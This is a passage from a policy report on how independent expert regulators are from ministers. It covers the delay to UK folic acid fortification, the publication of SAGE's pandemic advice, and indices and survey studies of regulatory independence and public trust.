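5. Two years later the committee reported that its recommendation stood. The Food Standards Agency's *Folic acid and colorectal cancer risk update* (2009) says that the agency told Donaldson, and that the chief medical officers would then advise ministers. This gave officials another chance to delay the advice or change its emphasis.

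Ministers did not act on the board's recommendation. In 2014 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was waiting for survey data, which were late (Hansard, 2014). The committee repeated its advice in 2017. The government consulted the public in 2019, announced in September 2021 that it would go ahead, and laid the legislation in November 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Millers have to comply from December 2026, nineteen and a half years after the board's recommendation.

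Some of this delay was reasonable. Almost everyone eats flour, so a possible link with cancer deserved a second look, as Lord Rooker, who chaired the agency from 2009 to 2013, accepted in a debate reported in Hansard (2013). The plan also raised a question of principle. The Conservative MP Greg Knight called it "mass medication" in a debate reported in Hansard (2018). An elected minister could have rejected the advice on that ground, and scientific evidence could not have proved the minister wrong.

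But for years no minister gave a clear yes or no. Rooker noted in 2013 that scientists had complained of this, citing folic acid as an example. In 2018 a minister explained that successive governments had preferred to promote supplements. That policy was not working well. Food Manufacture's *Folic acid in non-wholemeal wheat flour* (2021) reports that only 10 per cent of women in the poorest areas took supplements. The government's page *Folic acid* estimates that fortified flour will reduce neural tube defects by around 20 per cent. If that figure and the agency's are both right, fortification could have prevented some 140 to 180 affected pregnancies in each year of delay.

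This happened without anyone having to suppress or edit the advice. Publication kept the subject under discussion because campaigners and MPs could cite what the committee had said in 2006, 2009 and 2017, but it could not force a minister to respond.

Ministers can be just as slow when the agency wants to relax a rule. Because of BSE, the government kept cattle more than 30 months old out of human food, and the agency advised replacing the ban with testing. In December 2003 ministers were "still considering" this advice while the farm ministry, Defra, commissioned a study of the effect on the beef market (Hansard, 2003). The agency's board repeated its advice in July 2004, and the government accepted it that December, according to a paper held by the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Defra was again helping to influence how quickly a decision about food safety was made, although disruption to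 farmers is a proper subject for risk management.

### Pandemic science advice in 2020

The scientists who advised the British government on Covid-19 through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had no right to publish their advice. SAGE was not set up by an Act of Parliament and has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser, who was Patrick Vallance during the pandemic, normally chairs it and invites experts relevant to each emergency. SAGE assesses the evidence and the options for ministers, who make the decisions.

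For the first three months of the pandemic, the government did not publish SAGE's minutes or the names of its attendees. It had usually published minutes only after an emergency was over, and Vallance said withholding the names protected members' safety and shielded them from lobbying. Ministers told the public they were following the science, but nobody outside could check that claim.

In late April the *Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings. His attendance may have been harmless, since someone who briefs the prime minister needs to understand the evidence, but people who had seen no minutes could not tell whether he had only listened. In early May the government released a paper by SAGE's behavioural scientists with passages blacked out. Some of them objected that the missing text criticised measures ministers had been considering.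 Under a clause like section 19, the scientists' own organisation would have decided what to black out.

On 4 May David King, a former chief scientific adviser, launched a rival group called Independent SAGE and streamed its first meeting on YouTube. The government published most of SAGE's names the same day and a large batch of minutes at the end of the month. King's group may have sped up publication, although journalists and MPs had been asking for it for weeks.

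Independent SAGE showed its reasoning in public, as the official group, SAGE, should have done. It also campaigned for particular policies, which mixed assessment with management more than SAGE did. Its members were accountable only to one another, and its name made it easy to confuse with SAGE. If the government had published SAGE's advice from the start, there would have been less demand for a second group, and the public might not have had to choose between two sets of eminent scientists.

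The benefit of publishing became clear that autumn. On 21 September SAGE advised ministers to consider a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, but they chose milder measures. When the minutes came out on 12 October, ministers could no longer present their policy as simply what the scientists wanted. They had to defend it by citing job losses and the other harms of a lockdown, as they should have done from the start. Even so, the public learned of the disagreement three weeks late, while the epidemic was growing fast.

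### Cutting the remit

A government can also take a subject away from a body whose advice it finds inconvenient. The Food Standards Agency's authority over nutrition was weak from the beginning. Many food and farming businesses had told the government in 1997 that nutrition would distract the agency from safety, and the white paper divided responsibility for it. The agency would say what was in food, the health departments would keep wider public health policy, and the two would share matters such as fortification.

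In 2010 a new coalition government moved the agency's nutrition work in England to the Department of Health, and its work on food composition and authenticity to Defra. It did so without a new Act. The agency was still a non-ministerial department with the same board, the same right to publish and the same main objective in law. Ministers could take away much of the board's work more easily than they could change its number of members, which would have needed either an Act or an order put to legislatures across the UK.

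The department that had not acted on the folic acid advice was now also responsible for nutrition policy. The government could argue that one department should be in charge of public health, and that diet has more to do with smoking and exercise than with salmonella. Food Standards Scotland, which had kept nutrition in its remit, made the request that led to the committee's 2017 review.

Early in 2013 Ireland's food safety authority reported finding horse DNA in 10 of 27 beef burgers, and one burger sold by Tesco contained about 29 per cent horsemeat. Investigators then found horse in ready meals across Europe. This was mostly fraud rather than a danger to health, so in England it fell under duties recently split between Defra and the agency. Defra handled policy on what a burger should contain and research into authenticity tests, while the agency oversaw the council inspectors who enforced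 the rules. Before the split, the agency had done both. About 16 per cent of its survey work in 2001–02 concerned authenticity and nutrients, according to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003).

The government asked Chris Elliott, a food scientist at Queen's University Belfast, to review what had gone wrong. His interim report, in December 2013, recommended that research into authenticity testing and policy on composition go back to the agency. He dropped the recommendation from his final report the following September. According to Just Food, he explained that the question had become "very, very politicised". He still wrote that he was sympathetic to the idea, and he reported that many of the people he had consulted thought the 2010 transfer had confused responsibilities and contributed to the scandal.

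That is evidence of what people in the trade believed, but it doesn't prove that an undivided agency would have caught the fraud. Regulators elsewhere in Europe had no such split and also missed it. Elliott pointed out that departments would have to coordinate wherever the boundary lay. The government accepted his final recommendations, including a food crime unit inside the agency, and left the boundary where it was.

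### Clauses for a founding law

A law that sets up an expert body could deal with most of these problems in about a page. The time limits below are suggestions.

- **Advice.** The body must advise ministers when they ask and may advise them when they don't. It sets out its assessment separately from any recommendation, and states which groups of people it considered and how uncertain it is. Ministers may set general questions in advance and in public, but may not instruct it on its findings.
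- **Publication.** The body must publish its advice to ministers within 28 days, without needing anyone's approval. Its board meets in public and releases its papers beforehand.
- **Response.** Within 90 days, ministers must tell Parliament whether they accept the advice, and why not if they reject it. If they want more evidence, they must say what would settle the matter and set a date for deciding. The Climate Change Act 2008 already makes the government answer its climate advisers' annual reports by a fixed date. Under such a clause, ministers in 2007 could still have asked about cancer, but they would have owed the public a decision soon after the committee replied in 2009.
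- **Secrecy.** The law lists the permitted reasons for withholding information, such as personal privacy, trade secrets, national security and a real threat to someone's safety. The body decides whether a reason applies, withholds only the passages affected, says publicly that it has done so, and reviews the decision every year. If a minister insists on secrecy for national security, the minister must tell a committee of Parliament. Ministers cannot add to the list by regulation.
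- **Remit.** The law names the subjects that the body covers, and ministers can remove one only with a vote in Parliament, after the body has published its opinion of the change.

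## Measuring how independent a body is

Political scientists score a regulator's formal independence from legal documents and infer its actual independence from what the regulator and ministers do.

### Gilardi's index of formal independence

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, adapted an index of central bank independence so that it would fit any regulator. It has 21 questions in five groups:

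- the status of the agency's head (six questions);
- the status of its board members (the same six);
- relations with government and parliament (four);
- finance and organisation (four);
- regulatory powers (one).

Each answer scores from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent). For example, a head with a term of more than eight years scores 1, one with a five-year term scores 0.6, and one with no fixed term scores 0. A head whom nobody can dismiss scores 1, and one who can be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.67. The score is 0.33 if the law has no rule on dismissal, and 0 if the appointer can dismiss the head at will.

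The index averages the answers within each group, then averages the five groups. If $s_{gi}$ is the score for question $i$ in group $g$, and $n_g$ is the number of questions in that group, the total is

$$I=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{g=1}^{5}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}s_{gi}.$$

The groups count equally, so a question carries more weight if its group has fewer questions. The single question on powers makes up a fifth of the total, while each question about the head makes up a thirtieth. Gilardi admits that any way of combining the groups is arbitrary and chose equal weights because they are the simplest.

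### A score for the Food Standards Agency

The scoring below is this report's own, not Gilardi's. It is based on the *Food Standards Act 1999* as Parliament passed it, but the answers about money also depend on the agency's status as a non-ministerial department. It treats the chair as the agency's head.

| Group | Question | Legal position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and members | Length of term | Ministers decide when they appoint | 0.20 for both |
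| | Who appoints | Chair: the four UK administrations jointly. Members: one administration each | Chair 0.25, members 0.00 |
| | Dismissal | Only for bankruptcy, unfitness or failure to do the job | 0.67 for both |
| | Other government offices | No general ban | 0.00 for both |
| | Reappointment | Allowed without limit | 0.00 for both |
| | Independence required | No, but ministers must consider candidates' interests | 0.00 for both |
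| Government and parliament | Independence stated in law | No | 0.00 |
| | Duties to government | Ministers approve the agency's statement of objectives | 0.33 |
| | Duties to parliament | An annual report, for information | 0.67 |
| | Who can overturn decisions | Ministers, under conditions | 0.33 |
| Finance and organisation | Source of money | Parliament | 0.00 |
| | Control of the budget | The agency, within Treasury limits | 0.33 |
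| | Internal organisation | The agency | 1.00 |
| | Staffing | The agency, but a minister approves numbers and terms | 0.50 |
| Powers | Who regulates | The agency and the government | 0.25 |

The five group averages give a total of 0.27. The last column of the next table shows what the total would be if one group counted twice and the others once.

| Group | Group score | Total with this group doubled |
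|---|---|---|
| Agency head | 0.187 | 0.26 |
| Board members | 0.145 | 0.25 |
| Government and parliament | 0.333 | 0.28 |
| Finance and organisation | 0.458 | 0.30 |
| Powers | 0.250 | 0.27 |

Doubling a group's weight changes the total, $I$, by $(s_g - I)/6$, where $s_g$ is the group's score, so the weights matter little for an agency whose group scores are all fairly low. They matter more for a body with uneven scores. A regulator that scored 1 for powers and 0.2 for every other group would have a total of 0.36, or 0.47 with the weight on powers doubled.

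The scorer's judgement matters more than the weights here, because four of the zeros are debatable. The Act bars the chair and members from sitting in the House of Commons, which rules out most ministerial posts. A lenient scorer could treat this as a ban on other government offices, and the check on candidates' interests as a requirement of independence. Both readings apply to the chair and to the members, so four answers would rise from 0 to 1 and the total to 0.41. Gilardi's score for the agency is also 0.41, though he may have reached it through different answers.

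The scorer also has to decide who counts as the agency's head. The Food Standards Agency's *FSA executive governance review next steps* gives the board overall accountability for the agency's work, which supports choosing the chair. The agency appoints its chief executive with ministers' approval, and scoring that post instead would raise the total only to about 0.29.

### What the score means

Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 countries, using questionnaires he sent to their officials. The average score was 0.41 and the highest was 0.83. But 23 regulators scored zero because a ministry did the regulating itself. Without them the average is about 0.52, so even the lenient score puts the Food Standards Agency below the average for separate regulators. A below-average score is normal in its field. Regulators of food, medicines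 and the environment scored, on average, about half as high as regulators of electricity and telecoms, where governments have investors to reassure. In the 2002 data, Sweden's food regulator scored 0.48, Belgium's 0.44 and France's 0.37.

Some scores are hard to reconcile with a common-sense idea of independence. The UK's Medicines Control Agency scored 0.70, although it was an executive agency of the health department. The index also gives full marks on funding to a regulator funded entirely by fees from the companies it regulates. That makes sense for measuring independence from ministers, but it would be a poor measure of independence from industry. A regulator with no duty to report to parliament also scores higher than one that must publish an annual report.

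The most serious omission for an expert adviser is the right to publish, which none of the 21 questions covers. The Food Standards Agency therefore scores no points for section 19 of its Act, which gives it that right and is probably its best protection.

Hanretty and Koop tried to replace the arbitrary weights with statistical ones. In their model, a question counts for more if its answer helps distinguish generally well-protected agencies from the rest. The most informative question, with a weight of 1.52, was whether the head may hold other public offices, while the source of funding had a weight of only 0.13. They dropped the questions about who appoints the head and the board, and treated a regulator's powers as separate from its independence.

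These weights are less arbitrary than equal ones, but they reflect which protections tend to occur together in existing laws, not how much damage a minister could do by exploiting a particular gap. A budget cut can cripple a regulator even if funding rules are only weakly related to the other protections in its statute. The two indices still mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.83.

### Does legal protection work?

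*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared formal and actual independence at 16 Western European regulators. Its measure of actual independence, described in *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010), covers relations with both politicians and industry. The evidence includes how often people move between the regulator and politics or business, how often the regulator is in contact with each, who influences its budget and its rules, and whether appointments follow party lines.

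Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each regulator two scores from 0 to 1, one for how fully it belongs to the set of formally independent bodies and one for how fully it belongs to the set of actually independent ones. If legal protection were sufficient for actual independence, a regulator's actual score would always be at least as high as its formal score. If legal protection were necessary, the actual score would never be higher than the formal one. The method tolerates small departures from these rules, but Maggetti found that neither held. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection but were not very independent in practice. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than in law.

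Maggetti found that older regulators tended to be more independent of politicians. So did regulators with strong legal protection in countries with several veto players, meaning parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can act. Legal protection may therefore help if something else also restrains the government. Regulators that took an active part in European networks tended to be more independent of industry, perhaps because they could get information from their counterparts abroad rather than rely on companies.

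Across the 16 regulators, Gilardi and Maggetti report that each extra point of formal independence was associated with 0.37 points more actual independence from politicians. The standard error was 0.43, so the true figure could plausibly be below zero or above one. The cases show that legal protection does not guarantee actual independence, but there are too few of them to tell whether it helps on average.

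Hanretty and Koop had 87 regulators, but a much cruder measure based on the careers of 321 chief executives. For each regulator they calculated:

- turnover, which is 1 divided by the average number of years that a chief executive stays;
- political vulnerability, which is the share of changes of government followed by a new chief executive within six months.

A regulator with four chief executives in 20 years has a turnover of 0.2. If the government changed five times in that period and the regulator got a new chief executive soon after one of those changes, its vulnerability is also 0.2. Hanretty and Koop put both figures on a common scale, averaged them and subtracted the result from one, so that a higher number means more independence.

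After allowing for the rule of law and the number of veto players, an increase of one standard deviation in formal independence, a typical difference between regulators, raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar difference in the rule of law, roughly that between Spain and the UK, had more than twice the effect. On these estimates, Greece's financial regulator could become more independent in practice than Germany's only if Greece became as law-abiding as Norway and also gave the regulator the third-strongest legal protection in the sample.

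The finding about legal protection is fragile. Without the adjustments, the correlation between formal and actual independence is only 0.03. A likely reason is that governments write more protection into law when people doubt their promises. Italian regulators, for instance, score high on formal independence and German ones score low. The result also falls just short of conventional statistical significance if the window after a change of government is nine or twelve months instead of six.

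Turnover is ambiguous too, because a chief executive may survive for years by being obedient. Hanretty and Koop looked for such people and found few candidates. Only 26 of the 321 chief executives had served for 12 years or more, and 18 of those worked at regulators where no change of government had promptly brought in a new chief executive. Their measure also broadly agrees with Maggetti's record of how many heads left early (correlation 0.67).

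The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they answer different questions. Legal protection could be neither necessary nor sufficient for independence and still make it more likely, just as seat belts save lives even though some people survive crashes without one and others die wearing one. The studies also measured different things. A regulator that keeps the same chief executive for ten years but clears every decision with the ministry would do well on Hanretty and Koop's measure and badly on Maggetti's.

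Ministers may also respond to stronger legal protection by appointing more people with party ties. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, traced the party ties of about 700 people appointed to senior posts at more than 100 regulators in 16 countries. Of the fifth of appointees whose posts had the weakest legal protection, 14 per cent had ties to a governing party, compared with 35 per cent of the fifth with the strongest protection. The pattern remained after adjusting for the country, the regulator's size and the seniority of the post.

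Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that ministers who cannot instruct a regulator try to put an ally in charge of it. If so, rules that make a chair hard to dismiss should come with rules about who may choose the chair. But the study does not show that these allies did what ministers wanted, and the share of appointees with ties to a governing party varied by country, from half in Austria to 12 per cent in the UK and none in Denmark or Finland.

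A regulator can be independent in both law and practice and still fail at its job. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of the UK's Financial Services Authority, which received much of the blame for light regulation of banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

### The OECD's indicators

The OECD's *Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators* is the largest regular survey of how governments set up their regulators. It covers energy, telecoms, rail, air transport and water, but not food, medicines or nuclear safety, and it leaves out the United States. Its questions about independence concern relations with the government, staff and the budget, and some cover what happens in practice as well as the law. Separate scores cover accountability and the range of a regulator's activities.

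The latest round, from 2023, covered 149 regulators in 42 countries, according to the OECD's *The 2023 Indicators on the Governance of Sector Regulators*. The OECD's *Governance of sector regulators* compares the results for its member countries with those from 2018, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, all sectors | 4.11 | 4.14 |
| Energy | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Water | 4.39 | 4.39 |
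| Telecoms | 4.24 | 4.30 |
| Rail | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Air transport | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Accountability, all sectors | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Legal protection for regulators hardly changed in five years. It has some large gaps that the averages do not show, especially in appointments. Independent panels help to nominate the leaders of only 46 per cent of regulators. In telecoms, which scores above average for independence, governments nominate the leaders of 59 per cent of regulators without such a panel.

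The OECD also found that more independent regulators tend to have stronger duties to account for themselves. This fits poorly with Gilardi's index, in which a duty to report lowers the score. Governments seem to grant independence and impose these duties together, which makes sense if a regulator that explains itself is easier to trust with power.

These figures describe economic regulators, which set prices and police competition, and may not hold for bodies that judge safety. A food or nuclear regulator could still answer most of the questions and compare its answers with those of an energy regulator in the same country.

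### Signs that an outsider can check

A journalist or an MP who wants to judge one regulator does not need a dataset. Public records contain most of the useful evidence:

- **Early departures.** Appointment notices usually give the length of a term, so anyone can work out whether a head left before it ended. Maggetti counted heads who left before two-thirds of their term had passed. A run of departures soon after elections is more telling than a single one.
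- **Unpublished advice.** Agendas and minutes often mention papers that never appear on a regulator's website. It also helps to record how long each piece of advice took to come out, because a delay of six months can be as useful to a minister as suppression.
- **Overruled findings.** Ministers are entitled to reject a recommendation if they say so. It is more worrying if a scientific finding changes between a committee's draft and the published version, or if a department publishes a rival estimate without explaining the difference.
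- **Moves to and from industry.** Annual reports and professional networking sites show where senior staff worked before and where they went next. Thatcher, in *Regulation after delegation*, used this kind of evidence and found that European regulators and the companies they oversaw had recruited relatively little from each other. Restrictions on such moves are patchy. More than half of the regulators in the OECD's 2016 survey had none for professional staff.
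- **Party ties.** Ennser-Jedenastik counted people who had held office or stood for election for a governing party, worked for its politicians or joined it. Most of this is public, although quiet party members are easy to miss.

Rigid rules for counting these signs can mislead. Marcus Bokkerink left the Competition and Markets Authority in January 2025, at most 37 months into a five-year term. Maggetti's standard would count this as an early departure, since the limit for a term of that length would be 40 months. Hanretty and Koop's measure would exclude it because they counted chief executives, and Bokkerink was the chair. Even if they had counted chairs, they would have excluded him because he left about six and a half months after the change of government, just outside their window.

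Every sign also has innocent explanations. Heads may leave early because they fall ill or get better jobs, and a specialist who leaves a regulator may be able to find work only in the industry. The strength of a sign as evidence depends on how much more common it is at regulators under political control than at independent ones. If an observer thinks there is a one in four chance that ministers control a regulator, and early departures are twice as common where ministers are in control, one early departure should raise the estimate to two in five. A second departure is weaker evidence if both resulted from the same quarrel.

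The absence of visible interference is weak evidence of independence, because a fully obedient regulator might show no sign of it except party ties. Its head would serve a full term, and ministers would have no reason to overrule it or hold back its advice. Southwood's working party on BSE, for example, dropped a recommendation and left no public trace of it. It is better evidence if a regulator has published something its minister plainly disliked and its head was still reappointed.

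## Whether independence earns public trust

The case for the Food Standards Agency assumed that people would trust a regulator more if it were independent of ministers. Heather Hancock, then the agency's chair, told the House of Lords European Union Committee in 2018 that the critical need after BSE had been to rebuild public trust by removing ministers from decisions about food risks. This assumption could be false even if independent bodies make better decisions, because the public may still not believe them.

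If separation raises trust, this might be because people believe the body is free of ministers' control, notice that it publishes its reasoning or is good at its job, or feel that it shares their values. The reason matters to a government with limited money, because a ministry could publish its papers and hire better scientists without a new law.

Researchers usually measure trust by asking whether people would rely on a body to do a particular job. The Food Standards Agency's main survey asks how much people trust or distrust the agency to do its job of making sure that food is safe and matches its description. Experimenters more often ask people how much they agree with statements such as "I feel that I can trust" the agency, then average the answers. These questions don't measure perceived independence, which needs a separate question.

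### British food after 2000

The agency's surveys began in 2000, so they don't cover the years when the agriculture ministry was in charge. The National Audit Office reported that the share of people confident in the agency's role in protecting health rose from 50 to 60 per cent over its first two years, between 2000 and 2002.

Far fewer people believed the agency was independent. In 2002 only a third of the public thought that it provided independent and unbiased information, while 28 per cent thought it reflected the government's views and 23 per cent the food industry's. At least 27 per cent of the public must therefore have been confident in the agency for some reason other than a belief that its information was independent.

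The share who were "not very confident" hardly changed, falling from 11 to 10 per cent. Over the same two years, the share who had heard of the agency rose from 58 to 76 per cent. Much of the new confidence probably came from people who previously had no opinion, rather than from people who had distrusted the agency.

The BSE crisis was fading at about the same time, with deaths from the human form of the disease peaking at 28 in 2000 and falling to 17 in 2002. Some food also became safer. About 20 per cent of British chickens on sale carried salmonella in 2000, and by June 2001 the average was 5.8 per cent. Shoppers may have noticed fewer alarming headlines.

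In *Establishing a single, independent food standards agency*, John Krebs, the agency's first chair, instead attributes public trust to its honesty about risks and uncertainties and its open decision-making. He may be right, but he was not a neutral judge. The agency became separate and started meeting in public at almost the same time, so we cannot tell from the surveys which change people liked.

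The more recent figures make it even harder to explain public trust by independence, because trust has fallen and recovered while the agency's legal position stayed the same. The figures below come from the *Food and You 2 Annual Report* (Shillitoe, Clifford and Jenkins, 2026), which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

| Fieldwork | Trust the agency to do its job | Confident in the food supply chain |
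|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2023 | 78% | 76% |
| April to July 2023 | 69% | 68% |
| October 2023 to January 2024 | 72% | 72% |
| April to July 2024 | 69% | 69% |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | 78% | 77% |
| May to August 2025 | 79% | 77% |

The two columns move almost together, with a correlation of 0.92 over all eleven waves since 2020. Confidence in farmers, food manufacturers and restaurants also dipped in the spring of 2023, when food prices had just risen by about 19 per cent in a year. People who were unhappy about food in general seem to have rated the food regulator lower too.

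Even the question about openness followed this pattern. The share of adults who were confident that the agency was committed to communicating openly about risks fell from 79 per cent in the winter of 2022–23 to 70 per cent in mid-2024, then recovered to 78 per cent. The board met in public throughout, and it is unlikely that the fall and recovery came from people noticing changes in how open the agency was.

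The 79 per cent trust figure covers only people who knew at least a little about the agency, and they made up 58 per cent of the 5,898 respondents in 2025. About 46 per cent of adults therefore knew something about the agency and trusted it. Most of the others who answered the trust question were neutral, and only 1 per cent distrusted it.

Another survey, the Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026), found noticeably lower trust. It surveys around 2,100 people a month, and between January and March 2026, 60 to 62 per cent of those with some knowledge of the agency trusted it. Trust may have fallen since the previous summer, but differences in how the two surveys recruit people more likely explain most of the gap. Anyone comparing a new agency's trust score with the Food Standards Agency's should first check which survey the Food Standards Agency's score came from.

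### What makes a source believable

Before the agency existed, the psychologist Lynn Frewer and her colleagues interviewed people in Britain about why they believed some sources and not others. They then tested the reasons in a survey of 888 people, reported in *What Determines Trust in Information about Food-Related Risks?* (1996). Trust was high in doctors and consumer organisations and low in government and industry. Knowledge alone did not make people trust a source; they also wanted it to be accurate and to care about public welfare. They distrusted sources that had distorted information or been wrong before.

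Frewer and her colleagues also found that complete freedom did not produce trust, and that people most trusted sources that were moderately accountable to someone. This counts against the idea that more independence always means more trust, but it is consistent with trust in a body that answers to Parliament for its work without taking orders from a minister.

People's reasons for trust are also hard to separate. In *Exploring the Dimensionality of Trust in Risk Regulation* (2003), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon used a survey of 1,547 people in Britain about government regulation of climate change, radiation from mobile phones, radioactive waste, genetically modified food and genetic testing. People who thought the government competent usually thought it caring, fair and open too, and these answers were so closely related that they formed a single dimension of general trust.

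Scepticism about how governments make and carry out risk policy formed a second dimension alongside trust, so a person could score high on both. Such a person relies on a regulator but wants to see its reasoning. *Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls, 2007) calls this combination "critical trust". Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust*, which draws on the same survey, describes a wider shift from deference towards scepticism about official judgements.

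Legal independence can have little direct influence on people who have never heard of the regulator. Morvillo reports in *Why should citizens trust* that 82 per cent of EU citizens trusted scientists on food, but only 19 per cent knew of the European Food Safety Authority's role. Most people who trust food science in Europe must be relying on their trust in scientists in general or in their own doctor, or on not having been ill recently.

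### Experiments on independence and interference

An experiment can separate the effect of independence from the effects of everything else that changes when a government sets up a new agency. The most direct test is in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy* (Mazepus and Rimkutė, 2026), which gave 1,519 people in Finland and Slovakia a story in which the national parliament objected to the European Food Safety Authority's advice on storing aged meat. Half the participants then read that the authority had refused to change its advice, and the other half read that it would adjust its scientific recommendations to suit the parliament.

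Participants who read about the surrender rated the advice as less independent, but they did not rate the authority's legitimacy any lower. The legitimacy score averaged answers on four things: trust in the authority, acceptance of its procedure, acceptance of its recommendation, and willingness to eat at restaurants that followed the advice.

The quarrel itself did more damage. People who read about the advice with no mention of political pressure gave an average score of 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.20 for those who read that the authority had resisted such pressure. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation. An agency that resists a politician may therefore end up less trusted than one that was never attacked. That would be a reason to discourage political interference, but it gives the agency little reward for resisting.

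An endorsement by foreign food safety bodies and the World Health Organization raised the score by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect that was no longer statistically significant once Mazepus and Rimkutė allowed for differences between the two countries. Describing the scientific grounds for the advice made no clear difference.

The result about independence may not hold for other regulators or other disputes. The agency belonged to the EU, and the politicians were the participants' own elected representatives. A Finn who dislikes ministers pressuring a Finnish regulator might still think it proper for the Finnish parliament to correct an EU body in Italy. The dispute was also about steak, and participants might have reacted very differently to a story about a minister hiding evidence of a fatal disease.

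In *Independent agencies, credible policies?*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2025) studied people with a stake in European food policy. Those who considered the European authority more independent also tended to find its science more credible, but experiments did not consistently show that independence was the cause. Participants' existing views on the issue mattered a great deal. Someone who distrusts pesticides may call the authority independent when it restricts one and captured when it approves one, which would produce the correlation even if its statutory independence had no effect on credibility.

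People react to circumstances that suggest political motives. Cummings (2020), in *Politics affect public buy-in on COVID-19 vaccine, study shows*, describes two experiments that Yale researchers ran before the 2020 US presidential election. People were less confident in a vaccine if they read that it had been approved a week before the election rather than after it. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government scientist, raised confidence. The timing gave participants a reason to suspect that the approval had been rushed, although it was not information about the vaccine itself.

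Partisanship has the clearest effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the same evidence to defend spraying citrus trees with antibiotics under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. This allowed Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, to present identical scientific arguments to 5,566 Democrats, telling some that the agency had made its case under Trump and others that it had done so under Biden.

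| | Under Biden | Under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted spraying to stay legal | 28.6% | 21.1% |
| Share of a $1 bonus given to a group opposing spraying | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| Average value placed on an $8 orange juice gift card | $1.61 | $1.69 |

The Democrats also trusted the agency's evaluation less under Trump. But this did not measurably put them off orange juice, since the small difference in the last row could easily be chance. People can evidently tell a pollster they trust a regulator less without changing what they buy.

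This experiment varied the president, not the agency's legal protection, and it did not include Republicans. It supports independence only if people would see a more independent agency as less tied to the president. Burnitt and colleagues found one reason to doubt this in transcripts of American television news. When a programme mentioned an agency's regulation, it named a president's administration within the same 15 seconds nearly as often for legally independent agencies (34 per cent of cases) as for executive agencies (40 per cent).

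There are better grounds for hoping that a good procedure makes people accept decisions they dislike. Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues surveyed 9,022 adults in six EU countries for *Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*. Participants compared packages of reforms to the way the EU authorises pesticides. For example, the packages differed in whether assessors would look beyond studies commissioned by manufacturers and how closely regulators would monitor products after approval. Participants also said whether farmers should be allowed to use glyphosate, a controversial weedkiller. Later they saw a package they had rated highly and said whether they would accept a glyphosate decision they disagreed with if the EU reached it under those reforms.

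Participants were substantially more willing to accept an unwelcome decision if they strongly supported the procedure. The University of Amsterdam's *The case of EU Pesticides Regulation* (2021) reports 72.3 per cent support for one set of reforms. The design may exaggerate the effect, because people who have just praised a procedure will feel some pressure to be consistent, and accepting an imaginary decision has no consequences for them. Still, the participants were responding to where the evidence came from and what happened after approval, and a government could reform both without moving anyone out of a ministry.

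### American health agencies since 2025

The United States has since provided a less artificial test. The health secretary dismissed the whole federal vaccine committee in June 2025, and in late August the administration fired the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which the committee advises. Two series of polls cover the period, one on trust in the CDC for reliable vaccine information and the other on trust in its health recommendations.

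| | Vaccine information, April 2025 | Vaccine information, January 2026 | Health recommendations, 2025 | Health recommendations, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | About 70% | 55% | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | – | 46% | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 51% | 43% | 63% | 67% |

The January figures come from KFF (2026), a health research organisation. KFF's earlier figures are from the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. The other two columns are from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Trust in CDC has fallen dramatically in the last year*. Harvard's 2026 poll covered about 2,200 adults and ran from 19 March to 1 April, according to Scientific American.

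In both series, trust fell steeply among Democrats. Among Republicans, it fell by eight points in one and rose by four in the other. If people had simply been reacting to a loss of independence, trust among Republicans should have fallen in both. Many Republicans may have seen the dismissals as removing people they already distrusted. KFF found that majorities of Republicans trusted Trump and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to provide reliable health information.

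The timing also weakens the case that the dismissals caused the fall in Democrats' trust in the CDC. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* puts that trust at 88 per cent in September 2023. It had dropped by about 18 points by April 2025, before either dismissal, and it dropped another 15 by January 2026. A new president and a health secretary known for attacking vaccines may have been enough to start the fall.

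By January 2026 the CDC had also cut the number of diseases against which it recommended vaccinating all children from 17 to 11. A parent who trusted the old advice might distrust the new advice on its merits, regardless of who sat on the committee. The polls cannot distinguish that parent from one who was angry about the dismissals.

Republicans lost trust in the CDC earlier, when nobody had dismissed its experts. KFF's *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025) reports that trust among all adults fell from 85 per cent at the start of the pandemic to 57 per cent in July 2025, and that Republicans accounted for most of the drop. Keeping the scientists in place had not protected the agency's reputation with people who disliked the scientists' advice.

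Distrust spread to bodies that Kennedy does not run. OrthoAtlanta's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* reports that trust in state health departments fell from 80 to 66 per cent in a year, and in local ones from 82 to 70 per cent. People treated public health as one institution, even though these departments have their own offices and budgets.

### Official statistics in Britain

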